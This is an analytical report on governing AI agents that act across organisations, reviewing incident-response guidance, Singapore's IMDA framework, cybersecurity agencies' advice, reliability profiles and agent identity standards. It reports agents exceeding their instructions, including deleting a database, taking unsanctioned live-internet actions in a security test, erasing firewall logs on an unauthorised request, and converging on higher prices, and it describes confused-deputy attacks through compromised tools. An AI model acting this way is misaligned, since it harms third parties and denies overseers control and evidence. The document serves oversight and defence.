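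NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) centres on the "control incident", an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises the policies, controls or security measures its operator set. An event can be a control incident even if it affects no one outside the company. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

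The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Several would have helped in the cases above. Companies should restrict agents' network access, where possible to an approved list of sites, which might have kept the visa forms off the State Department's website. They should also build ways to stop an agent quickly, keep evidence, and set up a channel for affected third parties to report incidents. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

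Under a definition based on the operator's instructions, the Medicare breach clearly qualifies, and so would the deletion at Replit. The Drift thefts would not, because criminals directed them. The agencies likewise do not count actions that result from an attacker's hidden instructions as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction is sensible for engineers, who need different defences against intruders and against agents that depart from their instructions, but it matters much less to a customer whose data is gone.

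The kettle order falls somewhere in between. The document gives unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident, and the retailer's policy required a signature that nobody had given. But by the retailer's definition of "authorised", the agent had only reserved stock, as instructed. The retailer would have to decide for itself whether there had been an incident.

The retailer might not think the practices are meant for it anyway. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) says they are aimed especially at models before release and models with reduced safeguards. The agencies say that the practices "may also apply" to deployers of such agents, which is much weaker than recommending them to every company that buys one.

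Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does include practices on third-party reports and affected parties, but they are voluntary and give victims no right to be told. A reporting channel also helps only those who know that an agent harmed them and whose agent it was. Shambaugh knew that an agent was responsible but not whose it was, and Services Australia apparently knew neither.

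Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after an incident, and that governments are demanding change. Thallam suggests that Congress could set up an incident-reporting regime. A legal reporting deadline would probably have shortened the 29 days or more between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It could have done little to shorten the preceding 54 days unless it also required the company to look for incidents.

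Hoefer sees a difficulty with asking for more detailed reports, because a firm that expects to be sued has good reason to write as little as possible. A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were inadequate. That information could help engineers elsewhere prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use it against the company. Hoefer mentions recommendations from GovAI, a research organisation, to include near-misses in reports and find ways to encourage early and honest reporting. Protecting those who report would help, but too much protection could deny victims the evidence they most need.

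The agencies have not finished this work. After its May workshop, NIST listed areas for future work, including sharing information about incidents and updating its general guidance on cybersecurity incidents.

### What publicised incidents say about frequency

These cases are not enough to estimate how often agents harm other organisations. That would require knowing how many incidents occurred and how many opportunities agents had to cause one. Press reports cover some of the incidents but almost never include the number of opportunities.

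The UK AI Security Institute reports that it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, with its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks switched off, took the other two.

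That rate is alarming for the test, but it should not be applied to purchasing agents. The task was about breaking into computer systems, which is close to the behaviour that caused the trouble. A company that bought kettles with a restricted agent would face different risks. One model was also responsible for nearly all of the trouble, so a different selection of models could have produced a much higher or lower rate.

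OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so even a large number of incidents could be a tiny share of them. But a review finds only what its methods can detect. In September, Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* that both companies had admitted that incidents went further than they first said, so counts based on their original announcements would have been too low.

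The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Laboratories keep detailed logs and attract many journalists, so their incidents are over-represented. An agent that breaks into a health system makes international news, whereas two accounts departments would probably settle a mistaken order by email and never describe it as an AI incident. Cases are also more likely to become public if someone worked out that an agent was involved, so the most complete accountability gaps, in which the victim never learns this, are the least likely to appear in any collection.

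Some of these biases raise the number and others lower it, so we can't correct for them by assuming that the true number is higher or lower than it looks. A large marketplace could collect better data by counting the orders that agents placed in a year, the orders that either side disputed, and the disputes that the two companies could not explain even after comparing their records.

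## New guidance and profiles for organisations that deploy agents

Governments began publishing advice on agents in 2026 without waiting for such data. Singapore launched a governance framework for agents in January, and cybersecurity agencies from five countries wrote a joint guide. Later in the year, a US bank regulator wrote a framework for its examiners, and NIST released several drafts. The finished documents give much more specific guidance on how to run an agent than the older standards do, but little on what a retailer and a kettle supplier owe each other.

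There was demand for such guidance. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists about which work would most improve AI security. A risk-management framework for agents ranked tenth for importance and fourth for cost-effectiveness, which suggests that the participants thought a good one was still missing and worth developing. A way to manage and audit agents' permissions when they deal with outside systems ranked third for importance. The ranking concerns security, not accountability, and some of the authors work for firms that sell auditing or agent-monitoring services. RAND, a research institute that employs several of the others, had independent reviewers check for bias.

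### Who the advice is for

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is the most detailed of the new documents. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June, after more than 60 companies had commented on the January version. The framework is for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

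The retailer belongs to this audience, and so does the kettle supplier, because it has its own negotiating agent. IMDA therefore gives both companies the same advice, but each could follow it carefully without contacting the other.

Compliance with the framework is voluntary, and ignoring it carries no penalty of its own. However, Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* states that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions.

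*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, is for a wider group that includes governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. The software vendor and the retailer could both use it. It concentrates on attackers and on agents with too much access, because the six agencies that wrote it all work on cybersecurity.

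A third document, OCC (2026), is a framework from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency that advises bank examiners on how to evaluate banks' everyday use of SI, including agents, in areas such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. It partly fills the gap left by the model-risk guidance SR 26-2, which excluded agents, and one of the framework's sixteen components covers extensions to model risk management. Companies that use the other two documents mostly assess themselves, but an examiner can question a bank and pass judgement on its answers, which makes the examiner a forum in Bovens's sense.

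### Judging an agent before anyone switches it on

IMDA first distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, which people often confuse. The action-space is what the agent can do, given its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it can decide for itself what to do next, which depends on its instructions and on how closely a human is involved. For example, a coding agent that can change any file in a company, but only after a person approves each step, has a larger action-space and less autonomy than one that can read every file but change none.

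The framework then lists factors that make an agent riskier. Some affect how bad a failure would be and others how likely it is. Applied to the retailer's purchasing agent, they give a fairly worrying picture:

| IMDA's factor | What it affects | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Severity | Handles orders worth tens of thousands of dollars |
| Sensitive data | Severity | Knows the retailer's budget and spending limits |
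| Access to external systems | Severity and likelihood | Works on a marketplace that another company runs |
| Scope of actions | Severity | Can submit order forms as well as read listings |
| Reversibility | Severity | Can complete an order that the retailer cannot cancel alone |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Chooses suppliers and negotiates prices |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Takes many steps, some of which need judgement |
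| Outside provider | Likelihood | Comes from a vendor and runs on a laboratory's model |
| System complexity | Likelihood | Is a single agent, but negotiates with the supplier's |

The reversibility row is the most useful. IMDA points out that an action, such as entering into a contract or sale, may be hard to undo if it triggers further obligations. An assessor who took this seriously would have read the marketplace's terms and found that an accepted order binds both sides. The natural precaution would be to require a person's approval before the agent completes any form that could bind the retailer, which would have caught the kettle order.

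With this precaution, somebody would have to check every reservation. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale, and recommends choosing significant checkpoints for human review, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion without checking it. Version 1.5 recommends measuring how often human reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond. If a buyer approves 200 orders in a row, each within three seconds, the company can reasonably conclude that the buyer is not reading them.

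IMDA wants software to enforce these approvals where possible. An instruction in the agent's prompt is weaker because the agent may bypass or "forget" it. Lemkin's plain instruction to Replit's agent did not protect his database, but a software lock might have.

The method works less well for system complexity, the last row of the table. IMDA added this factor in version 1.5, and its example of a complex system is one in which several agents interact and make decisions together. The retailer has only one agent, so a busy assessor might rate the factor as low, even though the negotiation involved two agents, each in a different company's system.

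### Permissions and logs that mislead

The six agencies put more weight on an agent's permissions. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert.

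Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into using its powers on their behalf. The logs in the scenario look legitimate because every action took place under the agent's trusted identity. An investigator who relied on them would attribute the payments to the right agent but might miss the person responsible. Laboratory tests of attribution rarely include this difficulty because their logs usually aren't misleading.

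In another scenario, a malicious employee asks an agent that installs software updates to "clean up the firewall logs" while it is working. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the employee is outside the privileged IT group. This compromises the company's security and destroys evidence. Keeping logs where the agent cannot alter them would be a simple precaution, and it would also help with honest mistakes.

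The main remedy is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only once, at startup, because an approval may still be in force after the reason for it has gone. Checking permissions at every use would have prevented the server hardware purchase that Reid and colleagues describe, but not the kettle order.

The principle of least privilege can conflict with the experimental evidence on teams of agents. IMDA advises companies that use OpenClaw to set up several agents with narrow, clearly defined rules instead of a single all-powerful agent. But in the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, one remedy for the safety problems that teams overlooked was a lead agent that could change any file, and a security specialist would want to remove that kind of access.

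A company could try to get both benefits from an agent that can read everything and stop the others but cannot change files or spend money. It is uncertain whether such an agent would work as well, since the safety lead in the experiment could fix problems itself. For now, a company that splits up its agents for security should at least test the assembled system, not just each agent.

### Low-risk tasks and existing security rules

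The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is the strictest advice in any of these documents. They also say never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent. Sometimes a company would do better to simplify the process or stop doing it.

The guide's introduction describes agents as already operating in critical infrastructure and defence and supporting mission-critical work, where few tasks sound low-risk. The advice about low-risk tasks may therefore lag behind what organisations already do in the sectors the agencies most want to reach. This does not make the advice wrong, but it suggests that many organisations will need the rest of the guide, on how to limit the damage, more than the warning.

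Whether an action is "low-risk" also depends on who bears the risk. Searching for kettles would qualify under almost any reading. A large retailer might also classify a $36,000 order as low-risk, because it could absorb the loss or sell the kettles later. The small shop that lost its winter stock would classify the order differently, but nobody consults the shop, so the moral hazard problem arises again.

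IMDA's guidance is more permissive. It asks companies to weigh an agent's risks against its benefits and to use ordinary fixed software where that would work better. This gives companies more freedom to use agents well, but it also makes it easier for them to justify a bad deployment to themselves.

The six agencies also say that companies should manage agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks and not treat AI security as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware, communicate over ordinary networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. Companies already have people who control access, monitor systems and respond to incidents, and a separate AI department might duplicate their work or leave gaps between the two teams.

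This is persuasive for incidents such as the Drift thefts and the stray visa applications, which depended on access tokens and network restrictions that security teams already know how to manage.

However, the agencies concede that standards for securing agents are immature and that governance designed for humans does not always translate to agents. They also recognise that a failure can come from the way a system's parts interact, with no single bug to blame. Security teams look for somebody or something that broke the rules. In the kettle case both agents had proper credentials and stayed within their permissions, so a security review would probably have found no violation. Fitting agents into existing frameworks also carries over the assumption that one organisation owns the system under review.

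### Duties inside the company and outside it

The part of IMDA's framework on human accountability comes closest to addressing agents that act across several organisations. IMDA observes that companies usually assign responsibilities to fixed workflows, which an agent may not follow, and that accountability can become diffuse when many actors are involved. It recommends defining responsibilities clearly, both within the organisation and with external vendors.

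The January version already had this division. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* reports that deployers remain accountable for what their agents decide and do. They should allocate duties among their own teams and consider how to allocate responsibility along the value chain, meaning the series of firms that contribute to the agent.

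*Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, says a company should set out roles and responsibilities in its internal AI policies. When it works with outside parties such as model developers, it should clarify who carries which risks and obligations. It should also give users enough information to hold it accountable.

That advice on information is unusual and brings the framework closer to Bovens's definition than most guidance. But the advice is about users, so it does not cover the small shop in the kettle case, which was not a user.

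Version 1.5 refines the value chain by separating platform providers from the firms that build agent systems or applications. Suppose the retailer's vendor had built the purchasing agent on a cloud company's agent platform. The vendor would have written the agent's instructions, while the cloud company might hold the detailed logs and decide when the platform changed. A retailer that treated them as one supplier could easily have a contract with the vendor but need records from the cloud company.

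It makes sense to hold the deployer accountable because it chose to use the agent and usually gains from it, and because an injured party then has one obvious place to complain. However, the deployer may have to answer for a decision it cannot explain. IMDA addresses this partly through contracts. It also tells a company that uses another firm's agent to consider how limited its visibility and control are, and to count those limits as a source of risk. This is useful before the purchase, when the retailer can still choose a more open vendor. If something later goes wrong, the assessment mainly proves that the retailer knew it would be unable to see inside the agent.

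IMDA does recognise that problems can arise between companies that have no vendor relationship. In version 1.5 it added a passage on risks from multiple agents, noting that outcomes are harder to test for and anticipate when agents cross organisational boundaries, especially if a company cannot inspect the other's system. The passage covers agents that misinterpret a user's intent in different ways, and agents from competing companies that watch each other's prices and converge on higher ones.

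Price convergence is hard to address with any framework that relies on companies to assess themselves, because the companies, like the German petrol stations, may gain from it. A regulator or customers' group would have to look for the pattern, and neither could see the agents' records without help.

The six-agency guide and the OCC's framework also treat other companies mainly as suppliers. The guide warns against adding outside components to an agent without reviewing what access they carry, and says that if one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who takes over the second can reach the first. This is good advice for the retailer's dealings with the supplier's agent too, but that agent was genuine and had not been tampered with, so more suspicion about its identity would not have revealed what it meant by "authorised". The OCC's framework has separate components for accountability and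 for third-party and vendor risk. Its examiners evaluate a bank's use of SI, so the kettle supplier's use of it is outside their remit.

### NIST's unfinished documents

NIST's draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 could eventually matter more than any of these, because so many companies and other standards refer to the 2023 version. The emblem on NIST's 9 December 2026 announcement shows the same four functions as before.

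The revision is partly a response to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to a notice attached to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House used the plan to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions are unrelated to agents and would not change a company's duties to its trading partners.

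The passages of the 2023 framework to compare with the draft on accountability between companies are GOVERN 6 (third parties), MANAGE 1.4 (remaining risks) and the introduction to MAP (limited visibility). Extending MANAGE 1.4 to outsiders such as the small shop would improve the framework, as would asking trading partners to agree on what their agents' messages mean. If all three passages stay the same, the framework will still be a guide for a single organisation, however much it adds about agents. NIST is taking public comments, so companies that have had trouble with other firms' agents can still ask for changes.

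NIST is also preparing more technical documents called overlays. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, the catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies use to protect their systems, and adjusts them for a particular kind of system. The planned AI overlays include one for systems with a single agent and one for systems with several. NIST scheduled a workshop for 14 January 2026 to discuss progress on the overlays and a preliminary draft of a profile on AI and cybersecurity. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an online reference page, listed the overlays for generative and agentic AI as unscheduled but expected in the second half of 2026.

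An overlay may change practice sooner than a general framework because controls are concrete. A framework might recommend that a company monitor its agents, whereas a control can specify which events to log and who may read the log. Despite its title, the multi-agent overlay may not cover dealings between organisations, because a system with several agents can belong entirely to one agency, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance. Dealings between a government purchasing agent and a contractor's sales agent would need controls that both sides had accepted.

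Another draft encourages each organisation to integrate its risk management more closely. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces an update to its guide for organisations of all sizes on managing technology risk across an enterprise. NIST lists SI there beside cybersecurity, privacy, supply chains and other fields, and wants enterprises to express all these risks in comparable financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can decide where to spend money. This would help the retailer's board compare a rogue purchasing agent with a warehouse fire. A loss to another business would enter the comparison only if it led to a lawsuit or bad publicity for the retailer.

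Industry groups are writing profiles as well. The Cloud Security Alliance has one for agents, but it is an AI-assisted draft and should carry less weight than the governments' finished guidance.

### Whether anyone has tried the advice

IMDA has published the most practical evidence in version 1.5 of its guidance, which has case studies from more than a dozen companies and public bodies, including the bank OCBC, Tencent, Google and Workday. The case studies show that organisations can carry out at least some of the practices this new guidance recommends.

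The case study from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work, is one of the more detailed. Dayos replaced its own system for handling staff IT requests with an agent. Before the agent went live, the company scored every type of request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers:

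| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the user, while a reviewer regularly audits a sample |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections, changes to accounting codes | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, live software releases | Nothing |

Dayos reports that the change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study has no figures for how often the agent made mistakes or how many of those mistakes the audits caught, so it is better evidence that tiers are workable than that they are safe.

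The tiers are open to argument. Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible. An engineer can cancel someone's access in a minute, but the person may already have copied the data. The six cybersecurity agencies, which are concerned about excessive access, might well put the same requests in a higher tier. Two organisations can apply similar principles and still assign the same action to different tiers, which becomes awkward when their agents have to work together.

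IMDA also released its own case study on OpenClaw in May, drawing on the experience of Singapore's government technology and cybersecurity agencies and of companies including Grab and Microsoft. Besides narrow permissions, it recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, logging every action and which agent took it, and attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. These steps would make an investigation inside a company much easier, but they would not have helped Scott Shambaugh, because the person who ran MJ Rathbun was anonymous and had no compliance department to act on the advice.

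All this evidence is similarly weak, because organisations that contribute case studies to a government framework are likely to be proud of their systems, and nobody has compared them with organisations that ignored the framework. The Dayos example also takes place inside one company, where an engineer can refuse the agent's proposal, so it doesn't test the advice on dividing duties among firms.

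*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, MDDI's launch statement, announced that IMDA was also developing guidelines for testing agents, which may lead to better evidence. Bank examiners could learn even more because they can compare how different banks handle the same problem, although their findings are usually confidential. Two trading partners could run a simpler trial themselves. They would both follow IMDA's framework for six months, then try to explain a disputed order using only the records they had kept. If they needed any other information, they would know what the framework had missed.

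### Which documents bind more than one organisation

None of these documents requires two companies to do anything together. IMDA's advice on vendors comes closest, because a company that follows it may end up with a contract that binds both sides. But the vendor has to agree to that contract, and a counterparty the agent has just met on a marketplace will have agreed only to the marketplace's terms.

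| Document | Status | Whose duties it extends | Does it bind several organisations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework for agents | Voluntary, version 1.5 | The deployer's | No, though the deployer can bind its vendors by contract |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Government recommendations | Those of each organisation that designs, develops, deploys or operates agents | No |
| OCC's framework | Guidance for bank examiners | Those of the bank under examination | No, though examiners can ask how the bank manages its vendors |
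| NIST's draft SI framework 2.0 | Draft, open for comment | Those of an organisation that adopts it | No |
| NIST's overlays for agents | Planned | Those of the organisation that runs the system | No |
| NIST's guide to enterprise technology risk | Draft, comments closed on 7 December 2026 | One enterprise's | No |

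## Shared rules, agent identity and joint records between organisations

Two companies can take on duties to each other by joining the same marketplace, signing a trade agreement or adopting a common technical standard. In the kettle case, shared rules could have defined "authorised" before either agent used the word, and required each side to produce its records afterwards. Card companies already have similar rules for purchases by agents. For agents that deal with each other outside a marketplace or card network, most of the necessary institutions do not exist yet.

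### Rules for a marketplace

Reid and colleagues split the shared rules of federated governance into two layers. The agreement layer contains what the companies promise each other by contract. The infrastructure layer is the technology their agents use to deal with each other, such as message formats, identity checks and logs. This technology can reject a message immediately, instead of leaving the companies to argue later over a broken promise.

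| Control | Layer | Who can act | Likely effect on the kettle order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Agreement | The marketplace, or its members together | "Authorised" has one definition |
| Joint evaluation | Both | The marketplace hosts the tests and members take part | The mismatch might appear before a real order |
| Dispute clause | Agreement | The marketplace, or its members together | Someone can decide whose reading counts |
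| Liability terms | Agreement | The marketplace, or its members together | The companies know in advance who pays for unwanted stock |
| Enforced message format | Infrastructure | The marketplace | The form rejects missing details, but accepts a misunderstood "yes" |
| Acknowledgement of terms | Infrastructure | The marketplace requires it and both agents send it | Each agent restates the deal before committing |
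| Clearance period | Infrastructure | The marketplace | The buyer can cancel before the lorry leaves |
| Shared identity and signed logs | Infrastructure | The marketplace runs the system and members sign their own records | An investigator can join the two companies' records |

The marketplace could introduce most of these by itself, because it writes the terms and runs the software. The retailer could only ask for them, trade somewhere else, or have a person approve every order.

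A shared vocabulary is the most direct remedy for the kettle order and probably the cheapest. The acknowledgement of terms is a useful second check. If the retailer's agent stated that it was reserving 2,000 kettles with no payment due, and the supplier's agent stated that it was selling them, the marketplace's software could detect the difference and stop the order. This works only if the acknowledgement has a separate entry for payment. If both agents just repeated "authorised: yes", their statements would match and the software would miss the disagreement.

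A clearance period would have helped even if every check had missed the mismatch. The buyer typed the instruction on Thursday and opened the invoice on Friday, so with a two-day period the kettles would still have been in the warehouse. The supplier would bear the cost of holding stock for orders that buyers might cancel.

To make failures easier to explain, Reid and colleagues propose a joint record. Each company would keep a log of its own agents' actions and sign it by attaching a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Signing commits the company to one version of events, so the supplier could not add a request for confirmation to its log once the dispute had begun. A signature does not prove that the action happened, so the supplier could still have written a false entry in the first place, though comparing it with the retailer's entry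 for the same message might reveal this.

Another technique, taint tracing, labels each piece of information with its origin and keeps the label attached as agents pass the information on. Reid and colleagues suggest it for tracing malicious instructions. It could also have shown the supplier that the "yes" came from the retailer's agent and that no human had approved it.

Members will not adopt every control voluntarily. Sellers gain when their agents drift towards higher prices, so Reid and colleagues argue that the agreement has to make monitoring compulsory. The marketplace would watch for prices that move together and suspend the agents involved. That is sensible, but a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale also earns more when prices rise, so someone else may need to monitor it.

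Reid and colleagues present these controls as options to choose from, and there is little evidence of how well they work together. One encouraging precedent is a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The trial shows that competitors will build joint systems against a shared threat, but they may be less willing to share records that could help a trading partner win a dispute against them.

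If Microsoft, Amazon and Google build their agent platforms to different identity standards, companies using different platforms may be unable to join the same shared system. Reid and colleagues found no organisation with clear responsibility for connecting the platforms.

### Agents that meet on the open web

Without a marketplace, nobody can impose a vocabulary or a clearance period. A company then has two main options. It can restrict its agent to a few harmless actions and treat every outside message as potentially hostile. Or it can let the agent do more, but adopt voluntary identity standards and deal only with companies that have also adopted them.

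The second option depends on an identity issuer that strangers trust, and none exists. A commercial platform can identify its own customers' agents but has little reason to identify anybody else's. Agents that people run on their own computers, like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh, have no issuer.

The web had a similar problem with certificates for secure websites until Let's Encrypt, a free and automated issuer, largely solved it. Reid and colleagues think a standards body with government funding might be best placed to arrange an equivalent for agents, but none has taken on the job.

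Withdrawing an agent's identity is also hard. If a company's agent misbehaves, no one can reliably warn everyone who might later check the agent's credential. Current systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

Counting agent identities can also mislead, because one person or company can run many agents. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. A thousand good reviews of a seller by agents might therefore all come from one principal. For such reviews to be useful, the system would have to link each agent to a verified person or company and count each principal once.

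### What a reliability profile records

A company that cannot inspect another company's agent might instead rely on a trustworthy description of it. Hsu and colleagues propose a standard description, the Agent Reliability Profile, in a working draft dated September 2026. Each profile covers a single deployment at a financial institution and includes a claim, which tests can disprove, that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary.

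The draft writes the boundary of a deployment *D* as S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C). The complete profile is P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}. The letters stand for fairly ordinary things, as a hypothetical profile for the purchasing agent shows:

| Symbol | Meaning | Possible entry for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| T | How much the agent does without a person | Handles the whole task, but asks for help in defined cases |
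| O | Where it is meant to work | Buying household goods from registered marketplace sellers |
| A⁺ | Permitted kinds of action | Contacting sellers, placing holds on stock |
| A⁻ | Prohibited kinds of action | Moving funds, creating further agents |
| C | Controls around it | Approval above $10,000, a log of every tool call |
| E | Evidence, with the source of each item | Settings, approval logs, test results |
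| F | Floors, or conditions it must not fail | Never commits to a payment without a signature |
| V | How long the claim holds and what cancels it | Six months, or until the model changes |
| I | Issuer, subject, method and signatures | The retailer's named owner for the agent |

A retailer would need some changes to the scheme, because all 52 candidate uses in the draft are in financial services. Hsu and colleagues think the approach could work elsewhere if experts in each field wrote the definitions.

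The profile is stricter than a typical product description. Failing any minimum requirement blocks the profile, however well the agent performs on average. The agent's autonomy tier also depends on what people do in practice. If the retailer claims that a buyer approves every important action, but the logs show the buyer accepting everything by reflex, the agent goes into the next, more autonomous tier, whatever its settings.

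The amount of checking varies by level. At Level 1, the institution compiles the profile from its own documents and settings, without running the agent. At Level 2, the institution tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. A separate label marks agents that an assessor has tested in a shared environment with hidden scenarios. Those results allow comparisons between institutions but add no assurance about how the agent behaves in production.

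If the kettle supplier had received the retailer's profile before accepting the order, it would first have checked the signatures and confirmed that the profile described the agent it was dealing with. It would then have looked at the expiry date, the assurance level and any unresolved findings, and compared the proposed order with the permitted actions. Because the profile prohibited the agent from moving funds, the supplier might well have asked about payment when it saw an apparent order for $36,000.

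But the profile could have repeated the original misunderstanding. The draft grades actions in twelve classes, mainly by how easily they can be reversed, and treats placing a hold as less serious than moving funds. The retailer would have classed its agent's "yes" as a hold, and the supplier would have classed it as a purchase. Even an honestly prepared Level 3 profile might not have shown the difference, because the assessor works in the retailer's own environment.

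Good profiles of two agents are also of little use in predicting how the agents will behave together. For a system of several agents, the draft does require a record of who may delegate what and how credentials pass between the agents. The draft gives a counterparty no right to the underlying logs, so the profile would help the supplier decide whether to trade but might not help much in a dispute.

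### Giving the agent its own identity

A profile helps the supplier only if the supplier can tell that the agent on the marketplace is the one the profile describes. Many people currently give an agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an article from August 2026, warns that this creates accountability gaps, because the records then attribute the agent's actions to the person. If the kettle buyer had shared a password, the marketplace's log would have recorded that the buyer answered "yes".

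NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, and binding them to the user or system that operates it. In practice this takes several steps:

1. The retailer registers the purchasing agent and records who is responsible for it.
2. The agent proves its identity with a cryptographic key. One existing system, SPIFFE, issues such identities to running software.
3. The buyer delegates a limited task to the agent, and the retailer's identity server issues a short-lived credential for it.
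4. The marketplace checks the credential against the action the agent is attempting.
5. The retailer and the marketplace log the action under the agent's identity, with a link to the buyer.
6. The retailer withdraws the permission when the task ends.

Research on authenticated delegation has added detail to the third step. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate tokens for the user's identity, the agent's identity and the delegation that connects them. It also suggests translating instructions in ordinary language into precise permissions that software can enforce and people can audit. For example, "get a good price held" could become "reserve up to 2,000 units, no payment", which leaves much less to interpretation.

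NIST is still working out how to apply all this to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf and how to tie their actions to a human's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. The questions drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's August article, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

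The planned NIST project starts with agents inside a company, where control is easier. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for a possible later stage, so the first stage would not cover an unknown seller's agent.

NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, which draws on a post by the identity company WorkOS, describes NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative as a push towards shared ways to identify, authorise and audit agents, and identifies delegation over several steps as the hard problem that remains. The OpenID Foundation (2026) sent NIST comments from one of its community groups, which saw a mismatch between what people and agents expect of identity systems and what developers have implemented.

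Adoption is uneven even within one government. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that US intelligence official Doug Cossa said federal agencies have no unified system for identifying agents. The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety's *Agentic Security & Identity* (2026) does demonstrate a working design from end to end, with two users, two agents and a third-party service. This shows that the components can work together, but not that rival companies would accept each other's credentials.

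### The kettle order as a chain of tokens

Much of this work builds on OAuth, the standard that lets an app use someone's calendar without knowing their password. The app receives a token, a digital pass that specifies whom it concerns, what it permits and when it expires. An extension from 2020, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), lets software swap one token for another as a task moves along. If the retailer, the marketplace and the supplier all used it, the kettle order could run as follows:

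1. The buyer logs in, and the retailer's identity server issues a token that names the buyer as its subject.
2. The purchasing agent sends that token to the server together with proof of its own identity. The server returns a token for use at the marketplace. The buyer is still the subject, and the agent is now the actor.
3. The agent submits the order. The marketplace's order service exchanges the agent's token for one that the supplier's system will accept.

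The last token might contain the following, leaving out its expiry time and some technical fields:

```json
{
  "issuer": "marketplace identity server",
  "sub": "retailer / buyer",
  "aud": "supplier order system",
  "scope": "create_order",
  "act": {
    "sub": "marketplace / order service",
    "act": {
      "sub": "retailer / purchasing agent"
    }
  }
}
```

"Sub" is the subject and "aud" is the audience, meaning the system that should accept the token. Each "act" is an actor claim. The outer one identifies whoever is acting now, and the one nested inside it identifies the previous actor. (In a real token the issuer field has a shorter name.)

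Under RFC 8693, earlier actors are for information only. When the supplier's system decides whether to accept the order, it must consider only the token's main entries and the current actor, which is the marketplace's order service. If the supplier had a rule against accepting large orders from unattended agents, it could not rely on the purchasing agent's nested entry to apply that rule and would need another way to find out whether such an agent had placed the order.

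An investigator can still use the nested name as a lead, but only the marketplace's server attests to it, since the purchasing agent does not sign its own entry in the final token. If the server left out the agent or named the wrong one, the supplier could not tell from this token alone, and someone would have to compare it with the earlier tokens. Companies that want a useful chain should therefore keep records of every exchange and require this in their contracts.

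The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the buyer, so the agent does not appear in the record. A marketplace would have to forbid impersonation to preserve accountability.

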